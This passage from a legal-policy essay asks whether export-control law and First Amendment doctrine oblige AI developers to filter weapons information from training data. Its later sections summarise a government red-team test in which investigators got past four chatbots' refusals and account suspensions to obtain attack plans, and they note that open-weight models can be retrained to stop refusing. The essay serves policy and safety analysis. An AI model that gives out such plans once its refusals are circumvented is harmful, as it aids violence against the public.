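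The Ninth Circuit then withdrew its opinion so that it could rehear the case, but it never did. In a 2002 brief, *Defs.' Opposition to Pls' Motion for Summary Judgment*, the government complained that Bernstein was citing a decision that "no longer exists". The withdrawn opinion isn't a precedent, though its reasoning may still persuade other judges.

In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption source code on his website to show how computers work. The court sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules were valid, and told the lower court to apply intermediate scrutiny, a test for rules that affect both speech and conduct. The ruling still binds federal courts in Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee.

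*What can burning a draft card teach us about agentic AI?*, from the free-speech advocacy group FIRE, explains this test through the case of a man who burned his draft card in protest. The government must have an important interest unrelated to suppressing expression, and it may restrict no more speech than that interest requires.

The Second Circuit applied the same test in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001). It treated code that unlocked encrypted DVDs as speech, but upheld a ban on distributing it because the ban targeted what the code made a computer do.

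### The firearm files

Defense Distributed, a Texas company that publishes files for 3D-printing guns, has been fighting similar restrictions for more than a decade:

| Date | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 2013 | The State Department tells the company to take down its files under the ITAR |
| 2016 | The Fifth Circuit refuses to suspend the restriction during the lawsuit, without deciding whether the files are speech |
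| 2018 | The State Department settles and agrees to let the company publish; a federal judge in Seattle blocks this at the request of several states |
| 2021 | The Ninth Circuit lifts a later Seattle order that had blocked moving the files to the EAR |
| February 2026 | The Third Circuit rejects the company's challenge to a New Jersey law |

New Jersey law makes it a crime to give code for printing a gun to anyone in the state who is not a registered or licensed manufacturer. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), the Third Circuit held that the First Amendment can cover code, but that the person claiming protection must show that the particular use involves expressing ideas. The court said judges should consider what kind of code it is, who is communicating with whom, how people use the code and what it tells them.

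Defense Distributed mostly listed its file types and asserted that the files had scientific, artistic and political value. The trial judge invited it to explain more, but it declined. It therefore lost before any court decided whether its files were speech.

Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) describes the ruling as improving technology companies' chances of protecting their code, if judges find it expressive enough. Defense Distributed, which lost the case, argues in its petition to the Supreme Court (2026) that the appeals courts now disagree about when the First Amendment covers code. The docket for the Supreme Court's *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026) shows that New Jersey first waived its right to respond, but the Court asked for a response, which the state filed on 25 November. By 2 December the Court hadn't decided whether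 to take the case.

The Third Circuit's ruling binds federal courts in New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware. In September 2026 a judge in Delaware upheld a similar ban because the challengers hadn't provided enough evidence that the code was expressive, according to CoastTV's *Federal judge strikes down Delaware ghost gun restrictions as unconstitutional*.

### Instructions for murder

Weapons text can also be ordinary English, and the leading case on such text is *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997). Paladin published *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers. A man followed many of its instructions when he murdered a woman, her disabled son and the boy's nurse in Maryland, and the victims' relatives sued Paladin.

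Paladin conceded, for its motion to end the case early, that it had intended criminals to use the book. Given that concession, the Fourth Circuit held that the First Amendment didn't protect Paladin from liability for aiding the murders. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, and Paladin settled in 1999. The decision still binds federal courts in Maryland, Virginia and nearby states.

The concession limits the ruling's reach. The court distinguished publishers who intend to help criminals from those who merely foresee that someone may misuse a book. A developer that trains a general-purpose model normally only foresees misuse. It could move closer to the first group if it advertised the model to would-be attackers, or let the model keep answering a user after its staff learned that he was planning a murder.

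### Collecting, reading and training

None of these rulings supports a ban on reading public text. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Supreme Court recognised a right to receive information and ideas. Engineers exercise that right when they read published papers on rocket motors, as do people who sort those papers for a training corpus. An illegally held secret is different, because a charge of wilfully keeping it doesn't depend on a licensing system.

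Training is harder to classify as speech, because a program processes the text. *Corley* held that a programmer's instructions to a computer are never protected speech in themselves, so the government could argue that training is conduct. But a law requiring developers to leave out certain subjects would apply based on the text's content, and courts examine such laws especially closely.

In *California's new chatbot law has a free speech problem*, FIRE argues more broadly that a developer's choice of training data is itself protected expression. This argument is more convincing for a small, hand-picked dataset than for one collected by a crawler that copies almost everything it finds.

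### Publishing a dataset or the weights

Publishing a dataset of public papers is much like publishing an anthology, so a developer required to get a licence first would have a strong prior-restraint claim. The claim would be weaker for the unpublished notes that specialists write to build a filter, because the government could argue that it was controlling new weapons instructions.

Weights are harder to call expression because nobody can read them as text. Under the Third Circuit's approach, a developer would have to show what the weights communicate and to whom. Its case would be stronger if it released the weights for researchers to study than if it supplied them only to run inside a product. *Corley* helps the developer somewhat, because the court in that case accepted that even object code can communicate information between programmers.

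The government's arguments may also conflict. To treat weights as technical data under the ITAR, it would probably argue that they contain information people can extract, but to avoid the First Amendment, it would prefer to call them a functional tool. If it restricts weights because they might reveal a missile design to a reader, the restriction depends on what they communicate. It would have a stronger case for restricting weights because they can be used to break into computers, regardless of what text the model produces in the process.

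### Are a model's answers anyone's speech?

A chatbot's answer is usually ordinary language addressed to a person, so it looks more like speech than a gun-printing file does, although nobody at the company chose the words. *AI and the First Amendment* (Barthold, 2026) argues that answers are speech, and that treating them as speech is better than letting the government decide what models may output. *AI companies don't want to be legally responsible for their chatbots* (Bhardwaj, 2026) argues that courts should hold developers accountable for the harm chatbots cause.

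Courts have only started to address the question. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, declined to dismiss most of a lawsuit against Character Technologies over a teenager's suicide. She wasn't prepared at that early stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech, but she let the company invoke its users' right to receive speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her ruling.

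Another Florida case concerns a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. The plaintiff claims that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan his attack (Capriel, 2026, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). OpenAI replies that a chatbot isn't liable for the criminal use of factual information (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). In October the company asked the court to dismiss three lawsuits over the shooting. A ruling could come closer than any so far to the problem of chatbot answers about weapons.

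A California ruling from August 2026 may also matter, although it wasn't about weapons. Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026), which strongly criticises the ruling, describes it as protecting companies when they block speech but not when they recommend it. By analogy, a developer's decision to filter a document might get more protection than an answer its model writes.

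If courts focus on listeners' rights, they don't have to decide who the speaker is. An American student has a right to receive information even if no human wrote it, much as she has a right to read an anonymous pamphlet. But this reasoning doesn't protect a foreign user abroad, who generally has no First Amendment rights.

The government could also compare some answers to tools. The Third Circuit discussed an earlier case that distinguished a book about mushrooms, which expresses ideas, from an aeronautical chart, which works more like a compass. A model's explanation of how missiles work resembles the book, while exact settings for a machine that makes missile parts look more like the chart, particularly if the user is expected to follow them without question.

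### The government's best argument

The government's best argument is that export control is narrow. It exempts most public information, and the information it does control can help foreign states build weapons. The 1981 opinion on the ITAR added that the public rarely needs technical data urgently, unlike political news, and that foreign arms makers have no constitutional right to receive it. It compared an exporter that helps a foreign enterprise to someone who gives information to a partner in a bank robbery.

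The Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). It voted six to three to uphold a ban on knowingly giving designated foreign terrorist groups training or expert advice, even on how to resolve disputes peacefully. The ban didn't stop Americans from speaking independently in support of those groups.

These arguments work well against a company that fine-tunes a model for a foreign missile programme, but less well against a public chatbot, because the developer usually doesn't know who is asking or why. A rule aimed at foreigners can also restrict Americans. After the Commerce Department's letter of June 2026, Americans lost access to Anthropic's two models along with everyone else. Deemed-export rules also restrict conversations inside the United States, where foreign residents have speech rights too.

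The claim of grave harm also depends on what the restriction prevents. Hoefer distinguishes two reasons for controlling a model: it adds to what an adversary can already do, or it simply has a sensitive ability. The first is easier to defend under the First Amendment, because suppressing an answer achieves much less if a foreign engineer can get it from a library or a rival model.

### Pressure to delete lawful text

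A developer may delete lawful documents from its training data for almost any reason, because the First Amendment restrains the government, not private companies. But if officials coerce the deletion, it becomes a constitutional problem.

In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. Distributors stopped selling the books. The Supreme Court held this unconstitutional, even though the commission had no power to ban anything. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Court again held that officials may try to persuade private companies but may not coerce them into suppressing speech.

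Suppose the Energy Department asks a developer to remove ten lawfully published reports on old weapons. A request without a threat is probably persuasion. It looks more like coercion if an official mentions the company's pending export licence or its government contracts. A precise request to return a classified document is easier to defend, because the government would be enforcing a law against keeping it.

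The developer may not want to sue an agency it depends on, and the people who wrote the reports may never learn of the deletion. Even if they did, they would have to show that the government caused it. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court dismissed claims about pressure on social media companies because the plaintiffs couldn't show a sufficient connection between that pressure and their injuries. Someone who wrote one page among billions would probably find that connection even harder to show.

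Zhang and Henderson point out that private conversations with officials might work for a few large laboratories, but that smaller developers need a clear process. A public process would also protect speech better, because outsiders could see what the government asked for and challenge it.

Congress could pass a filtering law openly, but the law would have to define the text it covered. FIRE argues that terms such as "excessive praise" are too vague in a California law that requires chatbot operators to limit certain conversations with children from July 2027. The Third Circuit rejected a vagueness challenge to New Jersey's firearm law because the law covered particular digital files with a particular function. A rule limited to machine-ready weapons files would therefore be easier to defend than one requiring developers to remove "dangerous weapons information", which could include a chemistry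 textbook.

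## Does existing law amount to a duty to filter training data?

Existing law does not amount to a duty to filter training data, though it gives some developers good reasons to do so, especially companies that plan to publish their models' weights. A company that scrapes the public web and keeps its model on its own servers may be liable for information the model releases, but the law mostly lets the company choose how to prevent a release.

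An obligation can still exist in practice without appearing in any statute. If developers that don't filter keep paying penalties and losing lawsuits, they have a de facto filtering duty. The argument that they already have one goes roughly like this:

1. Web-scale corpora contain some controlled weapons information.
2. Training a model on that information makes the model likelier to release it to someone who may not have it.
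3. Such a release is unlawful, and in civil export cases the government doesn't have to prove fault.
4. Filtering is an available precaution.
5. A prudent developer must therefore filter.

No published author appears to make the whole argument. Lexpert's *Export controls in the age of AI and LLMs* supports the first two steps for a developer that has restricted files. It warns that training on them can itself create a risk of breaking the law. Just Security defends the third step for closed models. Steptoe (2024) comes close to the fourth by listing data curation among the ways to reduce the risk of answers that contain controlled information. The conclusion is a reconstruction of where these claims lead together.

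*Mind the Gap* (2024), a paper on AI in military surveillance and targeting, calls a focus on training data "key to the efficacy of any proposed export controls". But this is an argument for new controls. The paper suggests that existing controls may be adequate for AI's hardware and software, and that data is the unsolved problem.

### Controlled text that the public exemptions miss

Most text on the open web is exempt from export control, so a critic could try to stop the argument at its first step. To survive, the argument needs a law that covers text on the open web and also imposes liability without fault. Few laws do both:

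| Law | Does posting on the open web usually free the text? | Civil liability without fault? |
|---|---|---|
| EAR | Yes | Yes |
| Part 810 | Yes | Yes |
| UCNI rules | Yes, if people can easily find the document | No, carelessness is necessary |
| ITAR | Not by itself | Yes |
| Atomic Energy Act (Restricted Data) | No | No |
| Espionage Act | No | No |

For a general scrape, the argument therefore depends largely on the ITAR. The argument concerns unclassified military data that somebody put online but that never appeared in a library, a patent or another channel the ITAR lists. A corpus of billions of pages probably contains some such data, though nobody has counted it.

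The first step is much easier to defend for specialised models. Friling Law warns that a dataset may be technical data if it reflects the performance specifications of listed weapons, encodes targeting parameters or includes simulations of controlled missions. But a developer that fine-tunes a model on such files usually does so because a customer wants the model to be able to use the information in them. Deleting the files would defeat that purpose, so the developer would instead restrict access to the files and the model.

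### One document or a whole subject

Training on a controlled manual can make a model more likely to repeat it, but usually not by much, because models rarely memorise text that appears only once in the training data. A model gives useful answers about missiles because it has learned from a large literature on propulsion, guidance and materials, nearly all of which anyone may read and export.

The argument for a duty to filter starts from documents that the law controls, but it treats deleting those documents as equivalent to deleting their whole subject. Filtering experiments such as *Deep Ignorance* have noticeably reduced models' knowledge by removing whole subjects, which means removing mostly lawful documents. Deleting only the controlled documents would do little to prevent controlled answers, and the argument gives no legal basis for a duty to delete the lawful ones.

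A defender of such a duty could reply that the developer is liable for the model's answer, so it should remove any text that makes the answer likely, even if the text itself is lawful. This argument is stronger, but deleting any particular text achieves less as models get better at inferring missing information from what remains. Filtering would still have some value, because a model that knows less about a subject makes more mistakes, and a wrong formula isn't technical data.

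### Penalties without fault

Criminal liability requires scienter, which a developer that scraped in bulk will rarely have. Most developers therefore wouldn't be liable under the Atomic Energy Act or the Espionage Act, but they could still face civil penalties under the ITAR.

Strict liability is an odd basis for a duty to be careful, though. A developer that filtered thoroughly is still liable for a single unlicensed export of a controlled drawing, while one that filtered nothing is not liable if it released nothing controlled. Strict liability does create a financial incentive to filter, but the size of that incentive depends on how often the government detects violations.

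The *Deep Ignorance* filter took less than 1 per cent of the computing power needed for training, so a similar filter might cost up to $1 million for a $100 million training run. If the government caught every release and imposed the fixed maximum ITAR fine of about $1.27 million, preventing one release could pay for the filter. But Just Security points out that someone who prompts a public model leaves little evidence that outsiders can find. If the government discovered one release in a hundred, the filter would have to prevent about 79 to pay for itself, even if every fine were the maximum.

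### Other ways to comply

A developer can also prevent illegal releases without filtering its training data. A reactor vendor with a dozen foreign engineers can apply for authorisation for each of them, but a chatbot developer can't do this for anonymous members of the public. Screening also works for small groups. In June 2026, as Reddie describes, the Commerce Department let a list of trusted partners regain access to Anthropic's Mythos 5, but Anthropic couldn't check the nationality of all its users. The developer of a public chatbot therefore has to rely mainly on refusals and output classifiers.

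In November 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, published evidence that chatbot safeguards can fail. That spring, its investigators had tried to get attack plans from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok without telling the developers. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, two of the chatbots gave information for building and detonating a bomb. The other two gave information for attacking the electrical grid, one with a drone and one with firearms. The investigators triggered safeguards on all four, including refusals and account suspensions, but got around them with common techniques. Each test took less than 12 hours.

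The test had limits. The investigators assembled the plans partly from outside sources and their own experience, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*, and GAO agreed that it had run too few trials for statistical significance. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* reports that some answers contained inaccurate maps or overlooked physical barriers. GAO claims the chatbots did in hours what would otherwise take weeks or months, but it didn't measure how long the work takes without AI.

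Even so, the findings are good evidence that a persistent user can get past refusals. OpenAI reviewed 325 of the responses and said that three, less than 1 per cent, fell short of its policies. If those three had been illegal exports, the other acceptable responses would be no defence under strict liability.

The findings are weaker evidence for filtering, because GAO didn't compare models trained on different data. GAO found that the information "wasn't new", so much of it may have been public and therefore exempt from export control. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* reports that the investigators used paid American accounts, so the test doesn't show how well developers screen foreign users. The chatbots suggested a hotel, a convention centre and electrical substations as targets, and a weapons filter wouldn't remove the pages that mention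 those places. A filter might have weakened the bomb instructions, unless the chatbot could find them by searching the web.

### What agencies have asked for

No agency has said that filtering training data is required, or that it would be enough. A separate GAO publication gives examples of defences identified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards body. The examples, none of which changes the training corpus, are reinforcing safeguards through human feedback, filtering users' instructions, and using a second AI system to detect attacks.

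The Commerce Department can write a detailed duty of care. Its November 2026 rule on chips expects exporters to keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* explains. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the exporter must resolve that before going ahead. No comparable duty exists for training data, so a developer doesn't break any rule merely by not filtering. But the agency's silence doesn't excuse an illegal export, and filtering isn't a complete defence to one.

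### Warnings and notices

A developer's public warning about its own models doesn't affect its strict civil liability, because the government doesn't have to prove knowledge. The warning matters more under laws that depend on what the company knew or suspected. Azman's *Owning the Code, Losing Control* says that in Britain an AI system may need an export licence if the exporter knows or suspects that the system's outputs could support programmes for weapons of mass destruction. A safety report that describes such a risk could help prove that the exporter suspected it. But the licence would restrict where the system could be exported, and wouldn't by itself determine what the developer trained it on.

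A notice from an agency is more serious, because it can identify a specific problem. The June 2026 letter to Anthropic threatened criminal as well as civil penalties, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. A company that ignored such a letter would find it hard to deny acting wilfully.

Zhang and Henderson write that the Secretary of Energy or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could also investigate first, by subpoenaing a developer to evaluate a model they suspect of disclosing nuclear secrets. If officials then told the developer which answers were illegal, it would have to block those answers or withdraw the model. A notice would create something like a filtering duty only if it named a document in the training data, and the duty would cover only that document.

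### Negligence claims

Private lawsuits could create a duty to filter indirectly, but export-control law is a poor basis for one. Under a doctrine called negligence per se, many American courts let an injured person use a statute to define what reasonable care required. The defendant must have broken a law designed to prevent that type of harm to that type of victim. Export control exists to protect national security and foreign policy, so a court might well decide that Congress didn't write it to protect individual victims. If an American attacked people at home with a chatbot's help, there would usually be no export. Even if there were one, the violation would be the export rather than the failure to filter, so the statute wouldn't make filtering the standard of care.

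Ordinary negligence law is a more promising basis for a duty to filter, because a court can require a precaution that most of an industry doesn't take. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held the owners of two tugboats liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though tug companies didn't generally supply radios. Judge Learned Hand, who wrote that opinion, later gave a formula for negligence in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), under which failing to take a precaution is negligent if the burden of taking it is less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the harm.

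Whether a developer would fail that test depends heavily on its other safeguards. Suppose an attack would do $10 billion of damage, an unprotected model creates a 1 in 1,000 chance of it, and a $1 million filter would halve that chance. The expected loss without the filter is $10 million, so the filter would save $5 million, well above its cost. If an output classifier already stopped 95 per cent of such attacks, the expected loss would be only $500,000 and the filter would save $250,000, less than its cost. If attackers got past the classifier half the time, the filter would save $2.5 million and again be worth its cost. These numbers are invented, and they leave out the value of the harmless text that a filter deletes, but GAO's results make the last case more plausible.

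The victim would also have to show that the attacker succeeded because of something the filter would have removed. Anthropic complained that GAO hadn't established what people could do without a model and so couldn't measure "uplift", the extra help a model gives. The victim would have the same difficulty, especially if the attacker could have found the instructions in a library.

### Discounts, contracts and settlements

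Officials can reward filtering without requiring it, since a good compliance programme can reduce a fine. For this reason alone, a lawyer might advise a developer to remove the obvious cases, such as pages that carry export warnings. The developer could still decide that a possible reduction wasn't worth much effort.

A government contract could create a duty to filter training data. Federal agencies reportedly more than doubled their use of AI from 2023 to 2024, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), so a clause requiring filtering would affect a growing market. A company that knowingly made a false claim about its filtering to get paid could owe triple damages under the False Claims Act, the main federal law against defrauding the government. But the clause would bind only companies that sell to the government, and some government buyers, such as weapons laboratories,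 would want models trained on weapons information.

Settlements could spread a filtering requirement. In 2024 Boeing agreed to pay $51 million over ITAR violations that included unauthorised exports of technical data. The State Department suspended $24 million of that on condition that Boeing spend it on compliance, and required the company to appoint an outside compliance officer. The department could write filtering into a similar agreement with an AI developer, and competitors might then start filtering to avoid enforcement themselves.

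The Anthropic dispute is the closest example so far, and it did not lead toward a duty to filter training data. Fable 5 returned with what *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) calls "tighter guardrails" rather than a new training corpus. A competitor that wanted the same outcome would improve its output classifier.

### Open weights

The case for filtering is strongest when a developer publishes a model's weights, because the developer can no longer make users run an output classifier, and users can train the model to stop refusing. *Self-Destructing Models* (2022) notes that adversaries can readily adapt a model to harmful uses once its parameters are released or leaked. American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* cites a Reuters report that Chinese institutions linked to the army had used Meta's Llama to build a military intelligence tool.

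*Self-Destructing Models* mentions the alternative of releasing weights only to people who sign an agreement, but a vetted user might pass the weights on. Filtering is one of the few safeguards that stay with the weights wherever they go. In the negligence example, the developer could no longer rely on a classifier to stop 95 per cent of attacks, so the filter would be worth $5 million again. Attackers could still retrain the model on the missing subject, but they would first have to find good text about it.

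The EAR probably exempt unclassified technology in published weights. The developer faces more legal risk under the ITAR and the Atomic Energy Act.

Zhang and Henderson suggest that the Atomic Energy Act may already be a "hard stop" to releasing some capable models, because safeguards added after training can be bypassed and nobody can recall published weights. That is too strong as a general statement of the law, since prosecutors would still have to prove the developer's state of mind. But if a developer's own tests had produced detailed weapon designs and it published the weights anyway, it would struggle to deny having had reason to expect harm. Filtering the data and retraining would be a sensible response to those tests, but so would keeping the weights private, so even then the law doesn't strictly require a filter.

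### The cost of removing too much

Liability would encourage developers to delete too much training data, because they can be fined for exporting a controlled drawing but not for making a model that is bad at chemistry. Vaccine researchers and missile-defence engineers need much of the same science as the weapons developers they are trying to stop. Just Security similarly argues that broad restrictions on models' answers would make American models less useful, while Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot worked without comparable export rules.

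In filtering experiments, models have mostly lost little performance outside the removed subjects, so a narrow filter may do little harm to a model's other abilities. But each experiment removed only one or a few subjects. A filter meant to prevent every ITAR violation would have to cover all 21 categories of the US Munitions List, which range from firearms to spacecraft.

Congress requires the Commerce Department to weigh drawbacks like these before it controls an emerging technology. According to Cremean (2025), in *AI Export Controls*, the department must consider whether other countries are developing the technology, how a control would affect its development in the United States, and how well the control would limit its spread abroad. She thinks many controls on AI software would be ineffective and any new ones should be narrow. A duty that grew out of fines and settlements would not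 go through this review. It would also be harder to challenge under the First Amendment and administrative law, which *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* examines, because there would be no rule for a court to review.

Universities might find such a duty especially hard to meet. A university that had to filter its training data would need people to read the suspicious documents, and under the deemed-export rules it couldn't safely give that work to many of its foreign computer-science students. Universities do 46 per cent of American basic research, according to American Action Forum, which worries that overly broad AI controls would shift research towards industry.
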